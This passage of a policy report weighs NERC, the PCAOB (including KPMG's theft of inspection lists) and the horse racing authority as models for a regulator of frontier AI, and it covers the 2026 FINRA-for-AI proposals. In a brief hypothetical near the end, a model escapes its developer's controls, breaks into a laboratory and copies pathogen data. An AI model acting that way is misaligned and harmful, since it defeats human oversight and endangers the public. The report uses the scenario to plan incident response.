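Some people in the electricity industry have wanted the E-ISAC to leave NERC. They argued that no internal policy would fully reassure a utility's lawyers while the center and the enforcement staff had the same employer. The firewall also depends on individual employees following it, and a company whose report leaked could not easily prove how NERC's auditors had learned of its violation.

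In 2014, a panel convened by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, recommended a related alternative, a new industry-led cybersecurity body modelled on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Through that institute, nuclear plant operators inspect one another's plants and share lessons. It is separate from the federal nuclear regulator, but its members still have a strong reason to take its criticism seriously, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

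The Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council, a group led by utility chief executives, reviewed the E-ISAC in 2015. It favored keeping the center inside NERC, with clearer separation from enforcement and more guidance from members. The review led to the executive committee that advises the center today. The choice is notable because these executives ran companies that NERC could fine. They may have trusted the firewall between the center and enforcement, or they may have decided that influence over the center mattered more than distance from NERC.

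Keeping the E-ISAC inside NERC has practical advantages. NERC's assessments give the center a steady income, and NERC can use its alerts to require answers from companies, as it did after SolarWinds. An independent center would have to persuade companies to pay and to reply. Ball also argued that standards and threat-sharing complement each other, because standards set a common minimum while the center responds to threats that change from week to week.

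Finance already has an independent center, the Financial Services ISAC, a nonprofit also founded in 1999 that is funded by its members and does not fine anyone. About 1,000 brokers still joined FINRA's Fusion Center within five months, which suggests that separation from the regulator is not all that matters to them. Price may explain some of this, and FINRA can also draw on what it sees across its whole membership. Brokers could send sensitive admissions to the independent center and other reports to FINRA, but FINRA would then lose the reports from which it could learn the most about its own rules.

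As a compromise, Congress could strengthen the firewall inside NERC by writing the 2013 policy into law and extending it to FERC, with exceptions for crimes and immediate danger. At present NERC's trustees could weaken the policy, although members would probably stop sharing information if they did. Pilots would still have firmer protection, since they report to NASA rather than to their regulator.

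## The audit oversight board: leaked inspections and political control

Firms can influence their regulator through fees, votes and board seats. Congress tried to remove all three channels when it reformed the oversight of auditors, the accounting firms that check companies' financial statements.

Until 2002, auditors largely policed themselves. Large audit firms reviewed one another's work, and a Public Oversight Board, which the profession funded, oversaw the reviews. In 2000, when the board planned to check whether firms were financially independent of their clients, the accountants' professional association refused to pay for the work. Enron collapsed in 2001 and WorldCom in 2002, both after major accounting frauds. Arthur Andersen had audited both companies, and a rival firm, Deloitte, had recently reviewed Andersen's quality controls and passed them.

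Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). A firm that audits US public companies must register with the PCAOB, follow its auditing standards and submit to its inspections. The PCAOB can fine firms and bar them from this work.

Like an SRO, the PCAOB is a private nonprofit whose binding rules need a government agency's approval, but auditors do not run it. They can comment on draft standards and sit on advisory groups, but they cannot vote on the rules or on who joins the board. The SEC chooses all five members, and the law allows only two of them to be accountants.

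| | FINRA | PCAOB |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the board? | Member firms elect some governors; the board appoints the public ones | The SEC |
| Who pays most of the cost? | The brokers it regulates | The companies whose accounts auditors check |
| Who approves the budget? | FINRA's own board | The SEC |
| When can the SEC remove a board member? | After a hearing, for serious misconduct or neglect | At any time |

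### Why the audited companies pay

The PCAOB's main income is a compulsory "accounting support fee". Audit firms pay registration and annual fees, and the support fee covers the rest of the budget (SEC, 2011). Public companies originally paid the whole support fee. Broker-dealers began to contribute after Congress gave the PCAOB authority over their auditors in 2010.

The formula in Justia's *2021 US Code* (2021) divides the companies' part of the fee by market value:

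company's payment = total due from companies × (the company's average monthly market value ÷ the average monthly market value of all the companies that pay)

A company with 1% of the combined market value therefore pays 1% of the total. According to the PCAOB's *Accounting Support Fee*, most companies worth $75 million or less pay nothing, and the threshold for investment funds is $500 million.

Ho (2025) reported in *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* that the support fee for 2026 was $306 million, with companies owing $280.3 million and broker-dealers $25.7 million. At that rate, a company with 1% of the market would owe about $2.8 million. The PCAOB's total budget was $362.1 million, so even if auditors had supplied everything the support fee didn't cover, companies would still have paid about five times as much as auditors.

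This formula gives an audit firm little financial leverage, since a company's payment does not depend on which firm audits it or on that firm's inspection results. The cost is also spread widely. A company would need nearly half of the market's value to pay as large a share as one member of the NSX exchange did.

But the companies that pay have a stake in how strict audits are. Their shareholders benefit from strict audits, while their managers have to answer the auditors' questions and may prefer a cheaper audit.

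### How KPMG got the inspection lists

The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year. Its inspectors choose a sample of each firm's audits and examine the workpapers, the records of what the auditors checked and found. The PCAOB keeps its choices secret until shortly before an inspection, so that a firm cannot improve the chosen workpapers in advance.

In September 2014 the PCAOB reported on its 2013 inspection of KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms. It had found faults in 23 of the 50 audits it inspected, or 46%, up from 34% the year before. KPMG tried to improve its inspection results, partly by hiring people from the PCAOB. The SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019) describes in detail what followed, and KPMG admitted the facts in it.

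One recruit was Brian Sweet, who had helped inspect KPMG's audits. On his last day at the PCAOB in April 2015, Sweet copied confidential files to a personal hard drive. The files included the list of KPMG audits the PCAOB would inspect that year and its criteria for choosing them.

On Sweet's first day at KPMG, David Middendorf, the partner in charge of audit quality, asked him whether the PCAOB would inspect a particular bank. Sweet hinted that it would. He later testified that Middendorf told him the next day to remember where his paycheck came from. Within days, Sweet handed over the whole inspection list. KPMG had already locked most of the relevant workpapers, so it used the list mainly to prepare its staff for inspectors' questions.

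Sweet also had a friend at the PCAOB, Cynthia Holder, who wanted a job at KPMG. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Cynthia Holder, CPA* (2018), Holder sent Sweet a confidential document in May 2015. About two weeks later, Holder told the PCAOB's ethics staff about the job search and withdrew from work on KPMG. But in June Holder leaked again, telling Sweet that the PCAOB had cancelled a planned inspection. KPMG hired Holder that summer.

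The most damaging leak came from Jeffrey Wada, another inspector. In March 2016, after missing a promotion, Wada looked up the new list of KPMG inspections and read about a dozen clients' names to Holder over the phone. Wada was inspecting a different audit firm, but the PCAOB's database gave him access to KPMG's files.

KPMG had already issued its reports on these clients, but audit teams had 45 days to finish assembling their files. Middendorf and colleagues had staff use this time to re-examine the workpapers for seven banks and propose changes. To hide the reason, one partner told the audit teams that the review covered all 35 banks in a monitoring program.

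The changes worked. Inspectors had often criticized how KPMG checked banks' estimates of their loan losses, but in 2016 they found no such faults, and they singled out two of the re-examined audits as examples of good work. After the scheme came to light, the PCAOB inspected ten other KPMG bank audits and found such faults in six. These samples are small, but they suggest that the original results were a very poor guide to the quality of KPMG's work.

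In early 2017 Wada passed on the lists for that year, along with a résumé. The final list covered 47 audits, most of them still under way, so KPMG had more time to improve them. Sweet asked what to do with it, and Middendorf replied that the information was "too good not to use".

The scheme ended when Sweet warned a KPMG partner that the PCAOB would inspect one of her audits. The partner suspected that the information was confidential and told her supervisor. The matter reached KPMG's lawyers, and the firm reported it to the PCAOB. Neither the PCAOB nor the SEC had exposed the leaks, which had continued for almost two years.

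### Six convictions, all undone

Federal prosecutors charged six people in 2018. Sweet, Holder and two KPMG partners, Thomas Whittle and David Britt, pleaded guilty. Middendorf and Wada went to trial. In March 2019 a jury convicted them of wire fraud but acquitted them of conspiring to defraud the United States, according to *Former KPMG Executive And Former PCAOB Employee Convicted Of Wire Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. The judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison, Wada to nine months and Holder to eight.

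None of these convictions survived. Wire fraud involves a scheme to obtain money or property, so prosecutors had to argue that the inspection lists were the PCAOB's property. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled in another case that advance word of an agency's planned regulation was not property. King & Spalding's *Second Circuit Remands Appeals of Former PCAOB Inspection Leader* (2023) explains that the government then conceded it had not proved the lists were property. The court sent the case back so that prosecutors could drop it.

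The courts also threw out the four guilty pleas. Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024) reported that Holder, the last of the four to have her convictions thrown out, had already served her full sentence. Congress could avoid this problem for a future regulator by making it a crime to leak inspection plans, whether or not they count as property.

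The civil penalties remained in force. In June 2019 KPMG agreed to pay $50 million and hire an independent consultant to review its ethics controls, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). The settlement also covered widespread cheating on KPMG's internal training exams, including exams for courses the SEC had ordered after an earlier audit failure. Some auditors edited a web link to lower the pass mark and passed with less than a quarter of their answers correct.

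The PCAOB took longer to discipline KPMG's leadership. In April 2022 it fined Scott Marcello, the former head of KPMG's audit business, $100,000 for failing to supervise the people involved. The PCAOB (2022) called this its largest penalty against an individual in a settled case.

### Influence through jobs

KPMG gained influence over the PCAOB through jobs for its staff, although it could not cut the PCAOB's funding, vote on its standards or choose its board. Sweet and Holder leaked information while moving to KPMG, and Wada did so while hoping to follow them. The PCAOB's ethics rules prohibited such leaks, including by former employees, but relied heavily on people to obey them.

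The case does not show that KPMG had captured the PCAOB as an institution. KPMG wanted the lists because the PCAOB had severely criticized its audits, which suggests that the firm feared the inspections. Independent funding may have helped the PCAOB to be that strict, but it could not stop individual inspectors from helping a future employer.

Simple controls might have limited the damage. The PCAOB could have blocked Wada's access to KPMG's files when he moved to another firm. It could also have inspected a few extra audits each year, chosen at the last minute, and compared the results with those from its main list. A body that tests AI models would need similar precautions if its staff knew which dangerous abilities it planned to test next, because developers would be eager to hire those people.

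### The SEC remakes the board

In April 2025 the House Financial Services Committee considered a draft bill to abolish the PCAOB and move its work to the SEC. PCAOB chair Erica Williams called the plan a "significant risk" to investors (Bramwell 2025, *PCAOB Chair 'Deeply Troubled' By GOP's Plans to Shutter U.S. Audit Regulator*). The House included the plan in its budget bill, but the Senate dropped it before voting (Journal of Accountancy, *PCAOB chair to resign*).

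President Trump signed the budget bill on July 4. Eleven days later the PCAOB announced that Williams would leave on July 22. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, had asked her to resign. On July 23 Atkins invited applications for all five board seats and signalled that members' pay might fall (Ho, 2025, *SEC Chair Atkins Seeks New PCAOB Candidates, Signals Board Member Salary Cuts*).

In December the remaining members voted unanimously to cut the budget and their own future pay, and the SEC approved the budget on January 22, 2026.

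| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $399.7 million | $362.1 million |
| Accounting support fee | $375.9 million | $306 million |
| Chair's pay | $672,676 | About $323,000 |
| Other members' pay | $546,891 | About $317,000 |
| Staff at year end | 864 | 817 (planned) |

Acting chair George Botic pointed out that the PCAOB was already spending about 6% less than its 2025 budget allowed, so planned spending fell by only about 4%, but pay was cut much more. CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026) notes that the old salaries were high partly to attract people with private-sector expertise. Access to that expertise is one of the main reasons for choosing a private body over a government agency.

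The SEC also replaced four of the five members, keeping only Botic. The new chair is Demetrios Logothetis, a retired partner of EY, another of the four largest audit firms. The other new members are Mark Calabria, Kyle Hauptman and Steven Laughton. Those who left included Kara Stein, a former SEC commissioner. The law firm Parker Poe's client note *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* predicted milder inspection results and fewer enforcement cases.

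### The PCAOB in late 2026

The new leadership has begun to change the PCAOB's work. In June Logothetis set out plans to overhaul inspections and revise a new standard on audit firms' quality controls, and the board amended the standard in September. In August the PCAOB was preparing to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026).

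On November 19 the board approved a plan for 2026 to 2030 and a $350 million budget for 2027, about 12% below the 2025 level. The SEC must still approve the budget. Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, reports that enforcement will concentrate on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial harm. The KPMG leak might have been a low priority under that test, since it is hard to show that it caused any investor to lose money. A similar priority at an AI incident body would draw attention away from near misses.

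The PCAOB is still active, however. Its *All Updates and News Releases* (2026) shows that in November the board created five specialist enforcement units, warned 97 audit firms that they could lose their registration, and proposed a permanent inspection program for broker-dealers' auditors. The units are meant to focus on risks to "audit integrity" as well as to investors, so they could cover another case like KPMG's.

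The enforcement figures do not yet show whether the PCAOB has become more lenient. Penalties in audit cases fell by half in 2025, to $17.6 million, but that was above the average for 2020 to 2024, according to JD Supra's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*. Much of the 2024 total came from one $25 million fine against KPMG's Dutch firm. The new members also arrived too late to affect the 2025 figures.

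### Accountability or political control?

Atkins argues that the SEC was doing its job. The PCAOB has considerable power over private firms, and its fee "functions as a tax" on public companies, according to a statement quoted in King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026). Voters cannot remove the PCAOB's members, so someone who answers to elected officials should be able to control its spending and leadership.

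The budget record gives this argument some support. Christina Ho, a departing board member, noted that the budget had grown by about 40% between 2022 and 2025, although the PCAOB had underspent by more than 7% a year on average since 2018. Ho wanted deeper cuts. Atkins had objected to members' pay as early as 2007, so the pay cut was not simply retaliation against Williams's board. Earlier SEC chairs had also replaced PCAOB members. The SEC installed an entirely new board after the KPMG leak and removed another PCAOB chair in 2021.

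Critics of the changes reply that frequent replacement prevents the PCAOB from learning. One of them, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Atkins Treads Familiar Path with Audit Board Leadership Overhaul*, compared the turnover to having "amnesia every four years". The same article reports that Atkins wanted members who would spare companies and brokerages "unnecessary costs". These businesses pay the support fee. Audit firms had also objected to some of Williams's proposals, including one that might have given them a greater duty to detect fraud. Neither group could vote Williams out, but both might benefit from a less demanding board. Industry can therefore gain from political control without formal power over the regulator.

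The speed of the change is the critics' strongest evidence. Congress had declined to abolish the PCAOB, but the SEC remade it within about six months of Williams's departure, without needing a new law. An administration hostile to audit regulation could use the same powers to do much more damage.

It is too early to say that the SEC has weakened the PCAOB's inspections, and the staff cuts so far are modest. But the case shows how much such a body's independence depends on the agency above it. Congress tried to protect PCAOB members from removal without good cause, but the Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010. FINRA has more protection from the SEC, although brokers have more influence there.

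## The horse racing authority and the constitutional limits on private regulators

The SEC appoints the PCAOB's whole board, so courts have treated the PCAOB as part of the government. A body that runs itself faces a different objection, that Congress has given government power to private people. The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority writes and enforces national rules for thoroughbred racing under the oversight of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and its opponents have raised this objection in court for most of its existence. A law that created an SRO for AI would probably face similar lawsuits.

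### A national rulebook for racing

State commissions used to set their own rules on drugs and track safety. After several scandals, Congress replaced this system in 2020 with the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act, which gave the job to a private nonprofit incorporated in Delaware shortly before. According to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026), a law firm's guide to the litigation, this authority's track safety rules took effect in July 2022 and its drug rules in May 2023.

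The authority's design borrows heavily from FINRA's. The authority drafts a rule, and the FTC publishes it for comment. The FTC has 60 days to approve or reject it. The authority can issue subpoenas, search stables, impose fines and suspensions, and sue. It hires another private organization, the Horseracing Integrity and Welfare Unit, for drug cases.

One case shows how much power the horse racing authority has. Two weeks after a ban on a substance began, private investigators searched a veterinarian's trailer and found two buckets of it that the veterinarian had forgotten to remove. The authority fined the veterinarian $5,000 and barred the veterinarian from practice for 14 months, although nobody had tried to give the substance to a horse. An administrative law judge upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to review it. Duncan (2026) describes the case in *National Horsemen's Benevolent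 and Protective Association v. Black*, the latest federal appeals court opinion on the authority, and counts 3,307 enforcement rulings on the authority's website by June 2026.

The authority originally based its fees partly on prize money, and it billed the racetrack company Churchill Downs about $2 million. In April 2026 a federal district court found the formula "arbitrary and capricious", and the authority now charges per start. Congress could spare an AI body this kind of dispute by writing the fee formula into the statute, as it did for the PCAOB.

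### The coal cases

The private nondelegation doctrine dates from the New Deal. In *Schechter Poultry* (1935), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which trade groups drafted codes of fair competition that became binding once the president approved them. A year later, in *Carter v. Carter Coal*, it objected to a law that let the largest coal producers and a majority of miners set working hours for the entire industry, because this put some companies under the control of others whose interests might conflict with theirs.

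Congress tried again in 1937 with a law that let boards of coal producers propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld this version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards "function subordinately" to the commission, a test courts still apply.

The law behind FINRA dates from the same period, and appeals courts repeatedly upheld it between the 1950s and the 1980s. Duncan notes that those rulings relied largely on the SEC's control over FINRA's rules, and that none considered whether a private body may hold the executive power to enforce those rules. The doctrine then attracted so little interest that a *Harvard Law Review* comment, *Alpine Securities Corp. v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* (2024), suggested one could call it "dead to both academia and the courts", but the cases about racing and FINRA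 have revived it.

### The FTC gets the last word on rules

In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that the authority's power to write rules was unconstitutional because the FTC had to approve any rule consistent with the act, even one it thought unwise. When people objected to the authority's rules on horseshoes, for example, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the authority's judgment.

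Congress fixed this within weeks by giving the FTC power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the authority's rules. It took that wording almost directly from the law that governs the SEC and FINRA. The Fifth, Sixth and Eighth Circuits have since accepted the authority's rulemaking. Horse owners argued that the authority still wrote the rules in practice, but the Fifth Circuit replied that a private body may propose rules as long as an agency can overrule it.

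NERC is a legally riskier model than FINRA for a new law, because FERC can remand NERC's standards but cannot rewrite them, while the SEC can rewrite FINRA's rules. FERC has more control than the FTC had over the horse racing authority in 2022, since it can reject a standard on policy grounds and order NERC to write another. But if Congress wants to avoid litigation, it would do better to copy the SEC's power to rewrite rules.

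### Who decides to search a stable?

Federal appeals courts still disagree about whether the authority's enforcement powers are constitutional. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, upheld them in 2023. The Fifth Circuit struck them down in July 2024, and the Eighth Circuit sided with the Sixth two months later, over one judge's dissent.

The Fifth Circuit argues that the FTC's review comes too late. The FTC can review a fine from scratch, but only after the authority has investigated, searched, charged and punished someone, and the penalty usually applies during the appeal. If the accused person settles, the FTC may never see the case. The FTC also has no role when the authority asks a court for an injunction. Duncan compares the arrangement to a city that lets private car enthusiasts pull over speeding drivers and write tickets. Most people would say the enthusiasts were enforcing the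 law, even if the police reviewed the fines later.

The Sixth Circuit emphasizes that the FTC could adopt rules against overbroad subpoenas or require the authority to get permission before it sues. The challengers wanted the court to strike down the enforcement provisions in every application, and the court thought the FTC's potential control was enough to defeat such a broad claim. The Fifth Circuit answers that Congress gave the enforcement powers to the authority, and that the FTC cannot reassign them by rule.

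The Supreme Court put the Fifth Circuit's ruling on hold in October 2024, as Jenner & Block's *Racing on the Emergency Docket* recounts. In June 2025, in a related case, *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, it upheld the Federal Communications Commission's (FCC's) use of a private company to help run a fund for affordable phone and internet service. The company projects the fund's finances, and the FCC uses the projections to set what telecom carriers pay. The FCC appoints the company's board and approves its budget, and the company's figures have no effect until the FCC has had a chance to revise them.

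Three days later, the Court set aside all three appeals court judgments on horse racing and told the judges to reconsider, according to TrueNicks' *Supreme Court Agrees to Review HISA; Other Steps Remain*. The FCC case gave them limited help because the FCC's company was easy to call subordinate. It was "just doing arithmetic", whereas the racing authority makes policy and punishes people.

The Sixth Circuit reaffirmed its view in December 2025, and the Fifth Circuit reaffirmed the opposite view on June 11, 2026. The Eighth Circuit had not ruled again by July. The Fifth Circuit has suspended its decision, so the authority still operates in Texas and most other racing states. Separate litigation has blocked it in Louisiana and West Virginia.

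Oklahoma and other states petitioned the Supreme Court on May 15 to review the Sixth Circuit's ruling (*Oklahoma v. United States*, 2026), and the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority (2026) responded on August 28. The authority's chief executive has said it will also ask the Court to review the Fifth Circuit's decision. The circuit split makes it fairly likely that the justices will take up the question, but Congress could easily be debating an AI body before the Court answers it.

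FINRA is less vulnerable to constitutional challenge than the racing authority, even under the Fifth Circuit's approach. The court distinguished the two because the SEC has stronger powers over FINRA, but it expressly left open whether FINRA is constitutional.

### Expulsion before review

FINRA had already lost part of a case in another court. In 2022 a FINRA panel ordered the expulsion of Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Utah, for overcharging customers, among other violations. Alpine stayed in business while it appealed within FINRA. The next year FINRA accused it of defying an order to stop the violations, and opened a faster proceeding that could have expelled it at once. Alpine sued, arguing that expulsion would destroy it before any government official had considered the case.

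On November 22, 2024, the D.C. Circuit ruled by two votes to one that FINRA could hold its hearing but could not put an expulsion into effect before the SEC had an opportunity to review the merits. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Faces Constitutional Challenges After Appeal Ducks Issues* (2025) reported that the majority found that expulsion without a chance of SEC review probably violates the private nondelegation doctrine. The ruling is preliminary and concerns one firm, but another firm facing expulsion in the same way could seek the same protection.

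The third judge, Justin Walker, wanted to stop the entire fast proceeding because he thought FINRA exercises executive power throughout a case without enough SEC control. The majority avoided that question. Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire* explains that the majority also noted twice that FINRA was not enforcing any federal law or SEC regulation against Alpine in this proceeding. This suggests that FINRA might have fared worse in a case about federal law. An AI body that enforced safety duties written by Congress would be more exposed to this kind of challenge.

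The *Alpine* decision matters most for the containment stage of an AI incident. Suppose an AI body learns that a newly released model gives working instructions for making a pathogen, and the developer refuses to withdraw it. If the body could order the withdrawal with agency review only weeks later, the developer would cite *Alpine* and ask a court to block the order. A small company with only one product could plausibly argue that the order would ruin it.

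The body would have some good arguments for its order. Shutting off a model is easier to reverse than expelling a broker, who may never recover its customers. Courts also weigh the public interest before they block an order, and a danger to many lives would count heavily. But nobody should have to predict how a judge will apply *Alpine* while the model is still available.

Congress could avoid most of the constitutional problem by having a government official approve each withdrawal order. The body's staff would gather the evidence and recommend withdrawal, an official on call would decide within hours, and a full hearing would follow. This would add little delay if the agency had people who could judge the evidence on nights and weekends. Otherwise, the official would have to either approve orders without understanding the evidence or wait. NERC's statute is not a useful template here because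 a NERC penalty cannot take effect until at least 31 days after NERC notifies FERC, which is reasonable for a fine but far too long for an emergency.

### The supervisors lose their independence

In mid-2026, the Supreme Court sided with President Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter*. He had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the FTC, although the law allowed dismissal only for neglect or misconduct. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) takes the ruling to mean that presidents can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will, so any agency that supervises an AI self-regulatory body will be open to political control.

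Thomas argues that agencies' loss of independence makes a private board more valuable. The president cannot dismiss the directors of a nonprofit corporation, so the board could preserve some of that independence. Under this proposal, directors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board itself could remove them. The agency could veto new directors but would not choose them.

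The proposal would protect the directors better than their decisions. The nondelegation cases push Congress to give the agency power over the body's rules and penalties, and a president who controls the agency also controls those powers. An administration that wanted weaker safety rules could leave the board in place and rewrite its rules. To guard against this, Thomas would limit rewriting to listed subjects, require the agency to explain its reasons, and let courts review disputes.

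The rule that only the board may remove directors also carries a legal risk, because the racing authority has the same rule and the Fifth Circuit counted it as a sign that the FTC lacked control. A sensible compromise would be to let the agency remove directors for serious misconduct after a hearing, as the SEC can at FINRA. A court would then have more reason to call the body subordinate, while the president would have less leverage than under removal at will.

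Congress cannot solve the nondelegation problem by having the government appoint the board. Under a 1995 Supreme Court case about Amtrak, a corporation is part of the government for constitutional purposes if Congress creates it by special law to serve public goals and the government permanently appoints a majority of its directors. The directors of a body with regulatory powers would then probably be federal officers, whom the president could remove directly or through the agency. PCAOB members are already in roughly that position.

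### The dispute over a FINRA for AI

By August 2026 lawyers were applying these cases directly to AI. *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026) makes the most sweeping objection, that FINRA is itself unconstitutional and so a copy of it for AI would be too. Morgan is a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, which brings cases in favour of free markets. He relies on the Constitution's Appointments Clause, which requires federal officers to take office through set procedures, such as nomination by the president and confirmation by the Senate. FINRA's examiners, enforcers and rule-writers did not take office this way.

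Current law is against Morgan's argument. The Fifth Circuit has been the court most receptive to attacks on the racing authority, but it rejected the same claim. It applied the Amtrak test and found that the authority was private because its founders had incorporated it under state law and the government appoints none of its directors. FINRA looks similar. A 2007 Justice Department opinion gives Morgan some support, since it suggested that anyone with significant and continuing government authority is an officer, even in a private job. But the Fifth Circuit said that only the Supreme Court could replace the Amtrak test with that view. If the Court did so, carefully dividing powers between an agency and a private enforcer would not be enough to make the arrangement constitutional.

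Under the Fifth Circuit's ruling, an AI corporation created by Congress would meet one part of the Amtrak test. It would be safer for the industry to incorporate a nonprofit and for Congress to then recognize it by statute, as it did for racing.

Other objections concern how such bodies punish people. Ryan (2026) argues in *Quasi-Governmental Prosecution After Jarkesy* that FINRA, the PCAOB and the racing authority deprive defendants of jury trials and take over work that belongs to federal judges. Ryan builds on *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), in which the Supreme Court ruled that the SEC must go before a jury when it seeks fines for securities fraud. Trainers and owners accused of doping have raised similar claims, and courts have allowed several to proceed. If these claims succeed, an AI body might have to leave large fines to a government agency and the courts. That would hardly affect its incident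 response, since fines do little to contain a dangerous model.

Supporters want a private body because it can move quickly, but the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that the Constitution requires more public control as the body gains power over companies. Agency approvals and appeals then bring back the delays the private body was supposed to avoid. This happened in securities regulation, where Congress and the SEC gradually took control of decisions the industry had once made.

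According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law accepts in *Move Fast and Delegate Things* that the government lacks the expertise and speed to judge frontier models alone. Frazier calls this a serious argument for delegating authority to private experts, but considers it incomplete because supporters may overlook the constitutional barriers and the recurring failures of earlier self-regulators.

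The Cato Institute would divide the work among several private evaluators. One for cyber risks might answer to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks might answer to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would set minimum standards for all of them. The evaluators could write tests and carry out audits, but an agency would have to make or promptly review any decision that forced a company to hand over evidence or stop offering a model.

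Separate evaluators may work well for routine testing, where competition could improve the methods, but they would suit incidents less well. If a model escaped its developer's controls, broke into a laboratory and copied data on pathogens, the case would fall to at least two evaluators, and someone would have to decide which one was in charge while the model was still running.

Leaving coercion to the government is a better idea. It limits an incident body less than it would limit a general regulator, because several of the body's seven tasks need no legal power. The trade-off that Cato describes is most severe when a developer has to be stopped, because that is when speed matters most.

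### The powers an agency would need

The safest course for Congress is to satisfy the strictest court so far. The table lists the powers that the recent cases treat as important.

| Power over the private body | Ruling behind it | Does the SEC have it over FINRA? | Does the FTC have it over the racing authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite or delete its rules | Fifth Circuit, 2022 | Yes | Yes, since the amendment |
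| Investigate and sue firms without it | Fifth Circuit, 2024 and 2026 | Yes | No |
| Take away its enforcement role | Fifth Circuit, 2024 and 2026 | Yes | No |
| Remove its directors for cause | Fifth Circuit, 2024 and 2026 | Yes | No |
| Review a ruinous penalty before it takes effect | D.C. Circuit, 2024 | Yes for Alpine's expulsion, under the court's order | Only if the FTC or a judge pauses the penalty |

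Courts broadly support only the first power as a remedy, and the Sixth Circuit would uphold a body whose supervisor lacked several of the others. An AI statute could go further than the securities laws and let the agency halt any investigation or take over any case. That should satisfy the Fifth Circuit, but it would give a hostile administration a simple way to protect a favoured developer. Congress could discourage this by requiring the agency to publish its reasons whenever it steps in, with a delay if publication would reveal a security flaw.

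Budget approval is useful but probably not essential. The Supreme Court mentioned it in the FCC case, but the Fifth Circuit considered the final say over rules much more important.

An executive order could not grant these powers. The president can tell agencies how to use the authority they have, but only Congress can make a private body's rules binding on developers, require them to join it and pay its fees, or give an agency new grounds to punish them. The order proposed in 2026, which stalled, would have faced these limits however it was worded.

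An order could still start a voluntary body. Thomas, who considers legislation essential, suggests using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president sponsor agreements among companies and protect them from antitrust claims. Developers could form an early version of the body and write testing guidelines for CAISI to approve, and the government could then buy AI only from companies that followed them. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* also favours a voluntary start, and calls compulsory membership the "constitutional hinge". As long as companies can leave freely, a court has little reason to find that a private body is exercising government power.

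In an incident, a voluntary body would have the same weakness as the Frontier Model Forum, because a developer that refused to withdraw a model could leave. The government would then have to rely on its existing powers, as it did in 2026 when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable Claude Fable 5, a model the company had already released. According to Thomas, officials lifted the restriction after informal negotiations.

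## The 2026 proposals for a FINRA or NERC for AI

Because of the export controls on Fable 5, Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating with officials who had no set procedure. To avoid the same treatment, OpenAI first released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had vetted, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Both companies thought the government had overreacted. By the end of July there were four published designs for a supervised self-regulatory organization that could replace this ad hoc process, and the Treasury secretary had privately helped develop a fifth plan.

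### A law student's proposal and Google's version

Thomas published the first design in April, while he was a student at Harvard Law School. He argued that competition stops AI companies from being careful voluntarily, because a company that spends longer on safety tests releases its models later and loses customers. Anthropic had recently dropped a safety guarantee for its new models, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". A rule that bound every developer would remove the disadvantage of testing for longer.

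Under the April plan, Congress would create a supervising agency and require every company above a certain size to join a self-regulatory organization. The size test could combine computing power, revenue and research spending. The agency would recognize the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' existing association, as that organization. Each member would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency.

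In Thomas's example of how the rules might work, a developer's model scores above a set level on a test for biological risk, so the developer has to run further tests before releasing it. If the results are poor, the developer must make the model safer or hold it back. If the developer releases the model without finishing the tests, the Forum can suspend the model and impose a fine. If the Forum does nothing, the agency can sue to suspend the model.

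Thomas thought Congress might accept such a plan because it offers something to both sides. Opponents of heavy regulation want a federal law that overrides state AI laws, safety advocates want binding rules, and neither can pass a bill alone. Congress has not passed such a compromise so far.

In June, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) endorsed the idea under a new name, the frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. The paper links to Thomas's article and lists NERC, FINRA and the PCAOB among its precedents. It also lists the American Medical Association, a voluntary body that does not license doctors, whereas FINRA can bar brokers from the industry. These precedents leave unclear how much power Google wants a FARO to have.

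Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. At first, a frontier model would be one that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. The FARO or the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would then replace this threshold with a test of a model's capabilities, such as whether it can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

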